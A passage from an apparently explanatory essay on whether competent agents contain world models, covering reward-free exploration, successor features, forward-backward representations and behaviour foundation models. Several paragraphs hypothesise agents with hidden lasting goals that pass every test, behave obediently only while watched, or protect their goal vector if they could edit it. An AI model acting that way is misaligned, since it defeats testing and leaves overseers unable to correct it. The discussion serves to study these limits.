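| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
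| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

A competent agent switches bets between $r = 6$ and $r = 7$. A perfect agent would switch there only if the boarding probability were between about 0.64 and 0.74, so the tester now knows roughly what that probability is. With 100 attempts, a perfect agent would first bet on "at most" at $r = 70$, which narrows the range to between 0.694 and 0.704. The tester recovers the whole transition function by repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state. The proof uses only this small family of bets, so the agent doesn't have to be competent at every goal of depth $n$.

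An imperfect agent may switch bets in the wrong place. With $\delta = 0.5$, a bet is good enough if it wins at least half as often as the better one. The bet "at most 6" wins 35% of the time and the better bet wins 65%, so "at most 6" just qualifies and this agent could switch one step early. It could also switch one step late.

Rare events are harder to recover. If boarding succeeded once in a hundred attempts, ten attempts would produce no success about 90% of the time. A competent agent would therefore always bet on the low side, as it would if boarding were impossible. It would need to distinguish the two cases only when betting on 69 or more attempts. An agent with limited competence can therefore use a model that leaves out unlikely events.

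### Agents limited to one-step goals

The theorem requires goals with more than one step, and Richens and colleagues prove that this restriction is necessary. An agent that only ever has to bring about an outcome with its next action needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If the ferry gets a car across 70% of the time and the bridge 60%, the agent takes the ferry. It would make the same choice if the figures were 20% and 10%.

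The proof uses an extreme case in which the probability of each outcome is the same whichever action the agent takes. Every choice is then optimal, whatever those probabilities are, so no procedure can extract even a rough bound on them from the agent's choices.

The signposts to the airport are competent over many steps but serve only one destination, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and nobody could read travel times off the arrows. A complete set of signposts for every goal, including goals with several stages and alternatives, would satisfy the theorem's conditions. Together, the signs would contain the information in a map, even though a car following them would only look up the next turn. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

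### Experiments with imperfect agents

Real agents often do well on most goals but fail completely on a few. In that case $\delta$ is 1, and the theorem's guarantee is useless. Richens and colleagues tested whether their method still works for such agents. They generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement.

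They used a simpler kind of bet, such as ten successes in a row against $k$ failures in a row. In the ferry example, ten successes in a row have a probability of 0.028, which is between the probabilities of two failures in a row (0.09) and three (0.027). We can again estimate how likely boarding is from the agent's switch between $k = 2$ and $k = 3$.

| Steps of experience | Mean error, goal depth 10 | Mean error, goal depth 50 | Mean error, goal depth 600 |
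|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

For comparison, the probabilities of five possible outcomes average 0.2. The estimates from the least experienced agents were therefore poor, and those from the most experienced were fairly good. Every agent failed completely on some goals, yet the average error still fell with goal depth at about the rate the theorem predicts. At a given level of experience, increasing goal depth beyond about 100 hardly improved the estimates, probably because the remaining error came from what the agent had learned.

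These agents planned with an explicit model, although the extraction method used only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model an agent already has. It doesn't test whether agents trained without an explicit model acquire one, a claim supported only by the proof.

### Random choices and uneven competence

The original theorem covers only agents that never choose at random and see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. For agents that choose at random, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a fair coin between the two ferry bets wins half the time without knowing anything about ferries, and half is always at least 50% of the best possible rate. Any agent that reliably does better than this has to know something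 about the odds.

A more serious limitation is that competence is uneven. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers agents whose choices depend only on the current state and goal. It proves that, for any given failure rate below 1, every imperfect agent of this kind exceeds that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, an agent that does 1% worse than the best possible on one step does about 63% worse on a goal that requires a hundred independent successes at that step. So with an imperfect agent of this kind, we can't keep raising $n$ at the same $\delta$ until the model is exact.

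Lu and colleagues replace the global guarantee with a local one. If an agent performs well on goals that depend on a particular transition, its choices determine an accurate estimate of that transition, whatever it does elsewhere. Its behaviour on goals where it hasn't shown competence doesn't identify the true model. For example, a taxi driver who knows the airport roads well might have a badly wrong idea of the harbour. In their version, the tester must also supply the true probability to certify a transition, so the method is better for checking an agent's knowledge than for learning new facts from it.

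### Changed circumstances and causal models

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved an earlier, similar result by keeping the goal fixed and changing the environment. They study an agent that makes good decisions after many different changes to the process that generates its observations. In almost all decision problems of the type they consider, an approximate causal model can be recovered from these decisions. This model gives the effect of changing each variable as well as the correlations between variables.

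They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment. Suppose the treatment lowers fever without curing the infection that causes it. A doctor who knows only that fever and infection go together will miss infections. To keep making good decisions after every such change, the doctor must know which conditions cause which symptoms.

The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches decisions. It mixes two changes in varying proportions, finds the proportion at which the best decision switches, and calculates the model's parameters from many such points. As long as the agent's shortfall from the best decision is small, the errors in these parameters grow in proportion to it. The theorem assumes that the tester knows the agent's utility function and that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. It therefore covers a diagnosis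 but not an ordinary Markov decision process, in which actions change the state. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.

Richens and Everitt also prove that someone who recovered the full causal model could use it to find the best decisions for any other goal defined over the same variables. However, the agent's decisions reveal only the part of the world that affects its original utility. For example, a doctor who cares only about survival need not reveal, or even have, a model of anything that doesn't affect survival.

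### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a goal

These theorems recover a model from an agent's behaviour and a known goal. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer the goal from the agent's behaviour and a model of the environment. This usually requires an assumption about how well the agent pursues its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study this problem without that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

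We can treat a planner $p$ as a function that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. The agent's mistakes and biases are part of the planner. An observer who knows the policy $\pi$ completely, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, looks for a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because a planner can return $\pi$ for every input.

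A commuter's choice between a motorway and an old road shows how different the pairs of goal and model can be. She takes the motorway on ordinary days, when it is faster, and the old road during roadworks, when that is faster. On Fridays she still takes the motorway, although it is jammed and the old road would be faster. Most people would conclude that she wants to get to work quickly and forgets about the Friday traffic.

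Let $R_\pi$ be a reward function that gives 1 for the road she takes in each situation and 0 for the other road. Each of the following pairs produces exactly her behaviour.

| Reward function | Planner | Resulting description of the commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the travel time | Picks the faster road but forgets Friday jams | She wants to arrive early and sometimes errs |
| Zero everywhere | Returns her policy whatever the reward | She wants nothing and acts from fixed habit |
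| $R_\pi$ | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | She wants to make exactly these choices and never errs |
| $-R_\pi$ | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | She hates each of these choices and always does the worst thing |
| Plus the travel time | Reverses the reward, then plans as in the first row | She wants to arrive late and gets nearly everything backwards |

More observation can't decide between the rows, because they predict the same behaviour in every situation, seen or unseen. The choice still matters to anyone who wants to help her. An assistant that accepted the first row would warn her about Friday traffic, and one that accepted the last would send her down the old road on ordinary days, when it is slower. Armstrong and Mindermann show that without any assumption about the planner, an assistant can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst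 possible, whatever it does.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right pair

Scientists normally prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. A standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation by this measure doesn't rule out the strange pairs.

Any pair that fits the commuter's behaviour lets us compute her policy, simply by running the planner on the reward function. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But each of the three middle rows needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code. If $K$ is the complexity and $c$ is a small constant, then for every pair $(p, R)$ that fits,

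$$K(\text{strange pair}) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c \;\le\; K(p, R) + 2c$$

The strange pairs are therefore always among the simplest. The last row differs from the first only by two minus signs, so it is about as simple.

The sensible pair is probably more complex than the strange ones, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. It has to predict what the commuter does and also specify which of her choices are mistakes and how bad they are. People's biases involve a lot of this detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures, and even within one person.

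Other measures of simplicity do no better. If we also count computing time, the planner that ignores the reward still counts as simple, because running it takes no longer than running the policy. If we require the planner and the reward function to be equally complex, someone can use one strange pair for half the situations and another for the rest. The result does depend on using a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language that gives the sensible pair the shortest description, but only if they already knew which pair that was.

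People still judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", which go beyond both observation and simplicity. For example, someone who usually takes the faster road but avoids it on Fridays for no reason has probably made a mistake. Inverse reinforcement learning can work well with such assumptions, but it can't learn them from the behavioural data.

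### Lasting goals behind competent behaviour

Richens and colleagues avoid this problem because they know which goal the agent received and assume the agent is good at achieving it. Without the second assumption, an agent that bets on at most 6 successes might underestimate its chance of boarding, or might want to lose the bet.

Their theorem supports part of the case for a replaceable goal. The chance of boarding is the same whether an agent wants to cross the river or stay on this side, and an agent that serves both goals well must know that chance. Broad competence therefore requires a model that serves many goals, including untested ones. This fits Christiano's suggestion that a system which answers equally well about X and Y has a general ability that doesn't depend on wanting either.

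An agent can pass every test in the theorem and still have a lasting goal of its own. The ferry test requires the car to return to the quay eventually, with no deadline. Suppose an agent wants fuel whatever its instructions are, and visits a depot between boarding attempts. It still wins its bets as often as possible, so its failure rate is zero. A tester who sees only the opening signals will learn the boarding probability but not that the agent wants fuel.

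Someone who watched the whole journey would notice the depot visits and could reasonably suspect that the agent had a goal. They could test this by moving the depot or setting a deadline, as behavioural measures of goal-directedness do. Such tests can provide strong evidence that an agent is pursuing some goal, given ordinary assumptions about how agents work.

Behaviour can't prove that an agent has no lasting goal. An agent might follow every instruction during testing because it wants approval, but act differently in situations the tests don't include. More tests might expose it, but no finite set covers every situation. If the agent would obey in all situations, its policy is identical to that of an agent with no goal beyond its instructions, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies in full. This case is less worrying in practice because the two agents would always act the same way.

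Looking inside an agent can show which goal and model it has when its behaviour fits more than one combination. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and calling with a very strong hand. Her call is consistent with two explanations. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she is ahead, or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. If Alice were a program, we could read whether it estimated its chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it called when the chance of winning was high or low. This works only if the program's variables are accurately named, and a trained network doesn't have named variables.

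## Training a planner that takes its goal as an input

Engineers can design a network to take its goal as an input, as a route finder takes a destination, so that they don't have to search the trained network for it. In reinforcement learning, this means training an agent in a Markov decision process without a reward function, then supplying the reward function $R$ when someone wants to use the agent. Some methods learn only a model of the environment before receiving $R$ and do all the planning afterward, while others do nearly all the planning in advance for a range of goals.

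### Exploring without a reward

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts in an unknown environment for many episodes of $H$ steps and records what follows each action, but gets no reward. In the planning phase, it can no longer act. It receives a reward function, possibly chosen to expose gaps in its records, and must compute a policy whose expected reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible.

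Random wandering explores badly, because some states take a precise series of actions to reach. The algorithm therefore creates its own targets. For each state $s$ and step $h$, it makes up a reward of 1 for being in $s$ at step $h$ and 0 otherwise, and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find out how to get there. It then follows the resulting policies at random to collect data, and estimates each transition probability by counting:

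$$\hat{P}_h(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{N_h(s, a, s')}{N_h(s, a)}$$

Here $N_h(s,a)$ is how often the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and $N_h(s,a,s')$ is how often this led to $s'$. Estimates can stay poor for states that no policy has more than a tiny chance of reaching, because those states hardly affect any policy's expected reward.

Given a reward function, a standard planning program combines it with $\hat{P}$. The result has the same structure as the route finder, with a learned map, a planner written by engineers, and a goal they supply. Anyone can consult the map without running the planner. Although exploration is called "reward-free", the agent trains on up to $S \times H$ targets of its own during it, where $S$ is the number of states. The planner uses only the data from this training, not the policies.

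### The price of leaving the reward open

Jin and colleagues prove how many episodes of exploration are enough, and how many any algorithm needs at least. In the formulas, $A$ is the number of actions. The formulas leave out constants, logarithms and terms that matter less when $\epsilon$ is small.

| Problem | Episodes |
|---|---|
| One reward function, known from the start | $H^2 S A / \epsilon^2$ |
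| Any reward function, supplied later: lower bound | $H^2 S^2 A / \epsilon^2$ |
| Any reward function, supplied later: their algorithm | $H^5 S^2 A / \epsilon^2$ |

Leaving the reward unspecified therefore multiplies the experience an agent needs by at least about $S$. In a town with 1,000 junctions, the agent would need roughly 1,000 times as many episodes. It could then reuse the same data for any number of reward functions, whereas an agent that starts afresh for each reward must collect a new, smaller set of data every time.

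The extra factor comes from how much the agent has to know about each action. Suppose an action can lead to any of a thousand places, with nearly equal probability. An agent that knows the reward function needs to estimate only the average reward that follows the action. If the agent learns the reward function later, that function could assign high reward to any group of those places, so the agent must estimate all the probabilities. The proof of the lower bound constructs an environment in which the agent faces this problem at many states.

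However, the proof allows any reward, and uses a number of possible rewards that grows exponentially with $S$. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a related result for an agent that has to serve only $N$ reward functions, where the number of episodes grows with $S \log N$ instead of $S^2$. The two results are consistent, because if $N$ is exponential in $S$, then $\log N$ is proportional to $S$, and $S \log N$ grows with $S^2$. For a million goals, $\log N$ is only about 14, so an agent that has to serve a large but limited set of goals can need far fewer episodes than one that has to serve any goal.

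The gap between the data needed to learn with and without a known reward also depends on the environment's structure. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) claims that there is no such gap in linear Markov decision processes, where transition probabilities are a linear function of known features. For most practical problems, neither kind of bound is directly usable. A robot's camera can produce more images than anyone could list, so the methods below use neural networks to generalise between states. Their guarantees hold only to the extent that training succeeds.

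### Goal-conditioned policies

A goal-conditioned policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ receives a description of the goal $g$ along with the state. One way to train it is to learn the value of each action for each goal, moving the estimate toward the target on the right:

$$Q(s, a, g) \leftarrow r_g(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a', g)$$

The reward $r_g(s')$ is 1 if the new state $s'$ achieves $g$ and 0 otherwise, and an attempt ends when the agent succeeds. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest value for the goal it is given. It doesn't need to search, but by Richens and colleagues' theorem it may still contain an implicit world model.

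At first such an agent rarely reaches a distant goal, so most attempts earn no reward. A technique called hindsight experience replay relabels each failed attempt as an attempt at the outcome it reached. If a car sent to the harbour ends up at the airport, its journey becomes an example of how to reach the airport. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, trained agents to reach any of 148 positions in the video game Ms. Pacman. Ordinary deep Q-learning, which trains a network on the rule above, failed completely until they added this technique.

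Training fixes the kind of goal that the policy accepts. Touati and Ollivier point out that an agent trained to reach single places can't then go to the nearest of two places, or reach one while avoiding another. Its input can't express such goals, and it wasn't trained on them. The route finder can handle both with the same search, so planning in advance makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

### Successor features

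Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, predict what a policy will bring about separately from how much each result is worth. They assume that the reward for a step is a weighted sum of features:

$$r(s, a, s') = \phi(s, a, s')^\top w$$

For a driver, the features $\phi$ might be minutes and tolls, and the weights $w$ how much the driver minds each. The successor features of a policy are the discounted total of each feature that it can expect to collect:

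$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

An agent can learn $\psi$ without knowing the weights. When $w$ arrives, a single multiplication gives the value of a stored policy for the new goal. The agent then compares all its stored policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ and takes the most promising action:

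$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_i \; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top w$$

Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. They prove that the new policy does at least as well as every stored policy from every state, if the estimates are exact.

For example, suppose an agent starts in cell 3, the middle of a five-cell corridor. At each step it can move left, move right or stay, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.5. The first feature is 1 on each step the agent begins in cell 1, and the second is 1 on each step it begins in cell 5. The agent has two policies, "go left and stay" and "go right and stay".

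If it goes left, it is in cell 1 from $t = 2$ onwards, so its first successor feature is $0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + \dots = 0.5$ and its second is 0. If it first steps right and then goes left, it is in cell 1 from $t = 4$ onwards, so its first successor feature is 0.125. The figures for the right end mirror these.

| First action | Policy afterwards | Successor features | Value for $w = (1, 0)$ | Value for $w = (0, 1)$ |
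|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Go left and stay | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Right | Go left and stay | (0.125, 0) | 0.125 | 0 |
| Left | Go right and stay | (0, 0.125) | 0 | 0.125 |
| Right | Go right and stay | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |

Staying in cell 3 for one step before setting off gives 0.25 at either end. With weights $(1, 0)$ the agent goes left, and with $(0, 1)$ it goes right. The successor features are the same in both cases, so the agent doesn't have to relearn anything.

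The agent can also do things that neither stored policy does. Suppose it has a third feature for cell 4, and someone asks it to maximise that feature alone. It moves right to cell 4, where staying one more step before following either policy is worth $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$, while leaving at once is worth at most 1.25. It makes the same comparison at every step, so it never leaves. Starting from cell 3, this earns 1, the most any policy can earn, while "go right and stay" would pass through cell 4 once and earn 0.5.

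The method fails when the stored policies have too little to do with the new goal. Suppose the agent had learned only "go left and stay". Whatever its first action from cell 3, it would never expect to visit cell 5. All its actions would have a value of 0 for the weights $(0, 1)$, and it would have no reason to go right. Barreto and colleagues bound the loss for a new task $w$ by its distance from the nearest task $w_j$ that the agent has already solved:

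$$Q^{*}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a) \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\right)$$

Here $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of the feature vector and $\epsilon$ is the error in the estimated values. In this corridor, the distance between the two tasks is about 1.41, so the bound is about 5.7. No policy can collect more than 2, so the bound guarantees nothing.

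In one experiment, an agent crossed four rooms, picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones. It faced 250 tasks of 20,000 steps each, and the value of each type of object changed with every task. Agents with successor features earned more than twice the average reward of a method that reused old policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. This held even when the agent had to learn the features from its first 20 tasks.

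In another experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 target positions also learned to reach 8 test positions it had never trained on. But its designers had given it the distances to all 12 targets as features, so it already had features that described the test goals.

### Latent learning and salt appetite in rats

Barreto and colleagues compare changing the weights to an animal becoming thirsty or hungry, which alters how much it values water and food. Two experiments on rats suggest that animals can learn about their surroundings before the knowledge is useful to them, and can revalue what they have learned when their needs change.

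In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published an experiment in which they put hungry rats in a maze of 14 T-shaped units once a day. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and a third found it only from day 11. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* plots the results over 22 days. On day 12, after a single meal in the maze, the third group did as well as the rats that had found food from the start, according to Macmillan's textbook figure *Latent learning of a maze*, which is based on the data. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had already learned the layout but had no reason to use it until they found food.

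The rats evidently didn't need food for most of this learning. It's less clear that they learned without any reward, because the unfed groups also improved somewhat during the first ten days, and getting out of the maze may have been enough of a reward to produce that improvement.

The second experiment changed the animals' needs instead of the food. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that a metal lever sliding briefly into the cage signaled a taste of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats found the taste disgusting and learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then depleted the rats of sodium. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, although intense saltiness had always been unpleasant to them.

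If the rats had stored only a value for the lever, it would have been negative, and they would have needed new experience to correct it. A prediction that the lever means salt, combined with a current need for salt, explains the immediate change. In the notation above, $\psi$ stays the same and the weight on salt switches from negative to positive. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* treats salt appetite in a similar way, and notes that laboratory animals almost never experience sodium deficiency because their food contains plenty of sodium. The rats therefore probably had not learned beforehand how to respond to a deficiency.

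Gnawing a lever doesn't produce salt, so the rats' behaviour wasn't a plan for getting it. The researchers switched on an appetite for salt that rats inherit, but they couldn't have replaced it with an arbitrary goal, as they could with an agent that accepts any $w$. The experiment supports a separation between what an animal predicts and what it currently values, within a set of needs that evolution had fixed.

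### Forward-backward representations

Successor features require someone to choose the features, or a set of earlier tasks from which to learn them. Touati and Ollivier remove both requirements. They start from the successor measure $M^\pi$, the discounted number of times that an agent following $\pi$ can expect to visit each later state and take each action there. The value of the policy for any reward function is then

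$$Q^\pi_r(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} M^\pi(s,a,s',a')\, r(s',a')$$

A full table of $M^\pi$ would be enormous, and an agent would need one for every policy. Touati and Ollivier instead train two networks to approximate it. Each outputs a list of $d$ numbers. The forward network $F$ summarises where the agent is heading, and the backward network $B$ summarises how to reach a state. A vector $z$, also of length $d$, tells the agent which policy to follow. Training looks for networks that satisfy both of these conditions for every $z$:

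$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s',a') = F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a')\,\rho(s',a'), \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

Here $\rho$ is how often each state and action occurs in the training data. When a reward function arrives, the agent turns it into a vector by averaging:

$$z_R = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\left[r(s,a)\,B(s,a)\right]$$

Substituting the first condition into the formula for $Q$ gives $F(s,a,z_R)^\top z_R$ as the value of the policy $\pi_{z_R}$. By the second condition, that policy always picks the action with the highest value. Changing any single choice therefore can't improve it, and in a Markov decision process such a policy is optimal. So if both conditions hold exactly, the agent has an optimal policy for every reward function without searching for one. If $F^\top B$ has an average error of $\epsilon$, the loss is at most $3\epsilon \lVert r \rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma)$, where $\lVert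 r \rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of the reward.

Training uses no outside reward. The algorithm draws vectors $z$ at random and adjusts $F$ and $B$ so that their predictions for one step agree with their predictions for the next. It can also explore by following the policies for random vectors, so that the agent pursues many randomly chosen goals during training.

Users can combine goals in ways that a goal-conditioned policy can't handle. The vector for reaching a state is $B$ of that state. Adding the vectors for two states sends the agent to the nearer one, and subtracting a multiple of a state's vector makes the agent avoid that state. Touati and Ollivier demonstrated both in mazes, with a simulated robot arm, and in Ms. Pacman. Their best agents matched goal-conditioned ones at reaching single targets, and learned faster in Ms. Pacman.

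The length $d$ of $z$ limits this method. In a finite environment, exact representations exist if $d$ is larger than the number of states times the number of actions, but in practice $d$ is far smaller. Many reward functions then produce the same $z$, and the agent ignores any part of a reward that is uncorrelated with $B$.

Suppose the representation in the corridor example can express only rewards that rise or fall steadily from one end to the other, and a user wants the agent to wait in cell 4. The true rewards are $(0, 0, 0, 1, 0)$. The least-squares straight-line fit is $(0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4)$, which is highest in cell 5, so the agent walks through cell 4 and stops at the end of the corridor. Touati and Ollivier saw a similar effect in a maze, where an agent with $d = 25$ often stopped right next to its goal instead of reaching it.

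Designers can use fewer dimensions by deciding in advance what rewards may depend on. In Ms. Pacman, Touati and Ollivier trained $B$ only on the player's position. The agent could then optimise any reward that depends only on that position, but it could not represent a separate goal about something else, such as where the monsters are.

### A humanoid that takes rewards as prompts

Researchers now call this problem zero-shot reinforcement learning and the resulting systems behaviour foundation models. According to *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a model gives an agent near-optimal policies for any reward function in one environment with little or no further computation.

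Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, applied the method to a simulated human body with 23 powered parts. In such a body, most random policies simply fall over, so exploration with random vectors produces little useful experience. They therefore added about 29 hours of recorded human movement. A second network learned to distinguish the recordings from the agent's own movements, and the policy had to do well by two standards at once:

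$$\pi_z \text{ maximises } \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(s,a,z)^\top z + \alpha\, Q_{\text{human}}(s,a,z)\right]$$

The first term is the forward-backward value of the supplied goal. The second estimates how closely the coming movements will resemble the recordings, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The researchers tested the resulting model, Meta Motivo, on 45 reward functions, 50 poses and about 1,000 recorded motions that were not used in its training. They compared it with TD3, a standard algorithm that they trained from scratch for every task, and with PHC, a method specialized for copying motions. Goal-TD3 is a version of TD3 that takes the goal as an input.

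| System | Separate training for each task | Average reward | Poses reached | Unseen motions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Yes | 250 | 98% | Not tested |
| PHC | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | 94% |
| Goal-TD3 | No | Can't accept rewards | 44% | 91% |
| Meta Motivo, 25 million parameters | No | 152 | 48% | 83% |
| Meta Motivo, 288 million parameters | No | 180 | 66% | 84% |

On reward tasks, the smaller model reached 61% of TD3's performance, and the larger one 72%. Goal-TD3 was better at following motions, so accepting a wider range of goals reduced performance there. These results show that one network can pursue many goals in a body that is hard to control, but that training for a single goal produces a better agent for that goal.

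Tirinzoni and colleagues also tested explicit planners. One with access to the simulator earned about 18% more reward than the smaller model, but it took at least 30 minutes to produce ten seconds of movement, while Meta Motivo took 12 seconds. Another planner, which used a learned world model, did so badly that they left it out of the main comparison. At least for this simulated body, keeping the learned model and the planner separate was much less practical than training a policy that combined them.

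When 50 people compared video clips, they judged Meta Motivo's movements more human-like than TD3's in 83% of reward tasks, and TD3's more human-like in 4%. They thought both systems solved the tasks about equally often, although TD3 scored higher. A reward for moving forward doesn't specify how to move, so Meta Motivo's way of moving comes from the recordings it was trained on. This is useful, but it means training has given the agent a preference that isn't in the supplied reward and that applies regardless of what the user asks for.

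The model performed poorly on movements unlike the recordings, such as those on the ground, and sometimes moved unnaturally when falling or standing. It senses only its own body, so it can't find its way around a room or handle objects.

### Turning a goal into a vector

Two papers from 2026 aim to simplify the training. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* learns features by predicting a compressed form of the next state. This training alone tends to make the features too similar to be useful, but adding a simple penalty that keeps them distinct makes the results competitive with those of more complicated methods. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* gives a one-step version of forward-backward learning. It predicts the future under the behaviour recorded in the data, then derives the goal-dependent policy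 from those predictions, so it doesn't have to learn predictions and the policies they depend on at the same time.

Other work deals with the goal itself. Many of these models find the vector for a new reward by least squares:

$$z = \arg\min_{z} \sum_s \left(r(s) - \varphi(s)^\top z\right)^2$$

The features $\varphi$ come from training. Fitting the reward to them by least squares minimises the error over all the states in the data, but the agent's success may depend on the few states where the reward is high. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) shows that the resulting policy can be worse than another that the same model already contains, and proposes a way to adjust the vector. A capable model may therefore behave poorly because the reward was badly translated, even if the model's knowledge of its environment is sound.

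The user also needs examples of states with their rewards. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) point out that if the reward is a person's approval, nobody can calculate it for a stored set of states. The agent has to act to find out what the person approves of. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon have the agent explore using the model's own policies, choosing between them much as a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown odds. The goal then comes from outside the agent, but the agent learns it gradually and meanwhile acts on an estimate of it.

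### An open goal and a trained disposition

In all these methods, training leaves the goal partly open. The corridor agent is equally good at reaching the left and right ends, so by Christiano's test it has a general ability and no preference for either end. However, $w$ and $z$ can express only some goals, and the designers may add preferences of their own, as they did with the humanoid.

Training teaches the agent to pursue the goal it receives. A goal-conditioned policy earns reward for achieving whatever goal $g$ it gets. A forward-backward agent's policy definition includes the rule $\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z$, which training applies repeatedly to random vectors $z$. Such an agent wants things in the behaviourist sense as soon as it has a goal, even one that nobody considered during training.

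The zero vector is a partial exception. If $z = 0$, every action has the same value, and Touati and Ollivier's agent acts at random. But Tirinzoni and colleagues draw their training vectors from the surface of a sphere, which excludes zero, so their humanoid never trains without a goal. Reward-free exploration separates the goal from the model more fully, because we can use the estimates $\hat{P}$ to make predictions about the environment without running a planner. A forward-backward model also makes predictions, but only about what will happen if the agent pursues some $z$.

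An agent can be disposed to pursue the goal it is given without being disposed to keep that goal. In the mathematics of these methods, $w$ and $z$ aren't part of the environment, so no action can affect them and no policy gains by protecting them. That would change if the vector were in a file that the agent could edit, or if people chose the next goal after watching the agent. Its actions could then influence which goal it received, and the formulas above assume that they can't.

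## Why limited agents mix their goals into their models

The methods that leave the goal unspecified make an agent learn more than any single goal requires. An agent with limited memory and computing time can save much of both by learning only what its goal requires, and it can't do some of its reasoning without a goal.

### Models that keep only what matters for value

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a small model should spend its capacity on what the planner will use. Many planners evaluate a policy $\pi$ by repeating one calculation, called a Bellman update. It takes a function $v$ that scores states, and averages the immediate reward plus the discounted score of the next state:

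$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim P}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every pairing of a policy and a function from those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same results from either model.

Suppose police close the middle exit of a tunnel and send half the cars to the north exit and half to the south exit. The true model gives the north and south exits a probability of one half each. In a simpler model, every car leaves by the middle exit.

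| What the driver cares about | From north exit | From middle exit | From south exit | Average, true model | Average, simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to the airport | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Minutes to the harbour | 5 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Chance of reaching the airport within 25 minutes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The simple model is wrong about every car, but it works perfectly for a driver who wants the shortest average trip to the airport. It would mislead a driver going to the harbour, or one who has a plane to catch and so cares about more than the average trip time.

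Each further goal rules out some of the wrong models. For an environment with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, Grimm and colleagues prove that $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave a set of equivalent transition models whose dimension is at most

$$|S|\,\bigl(|S||A| - mk\bigr)$$

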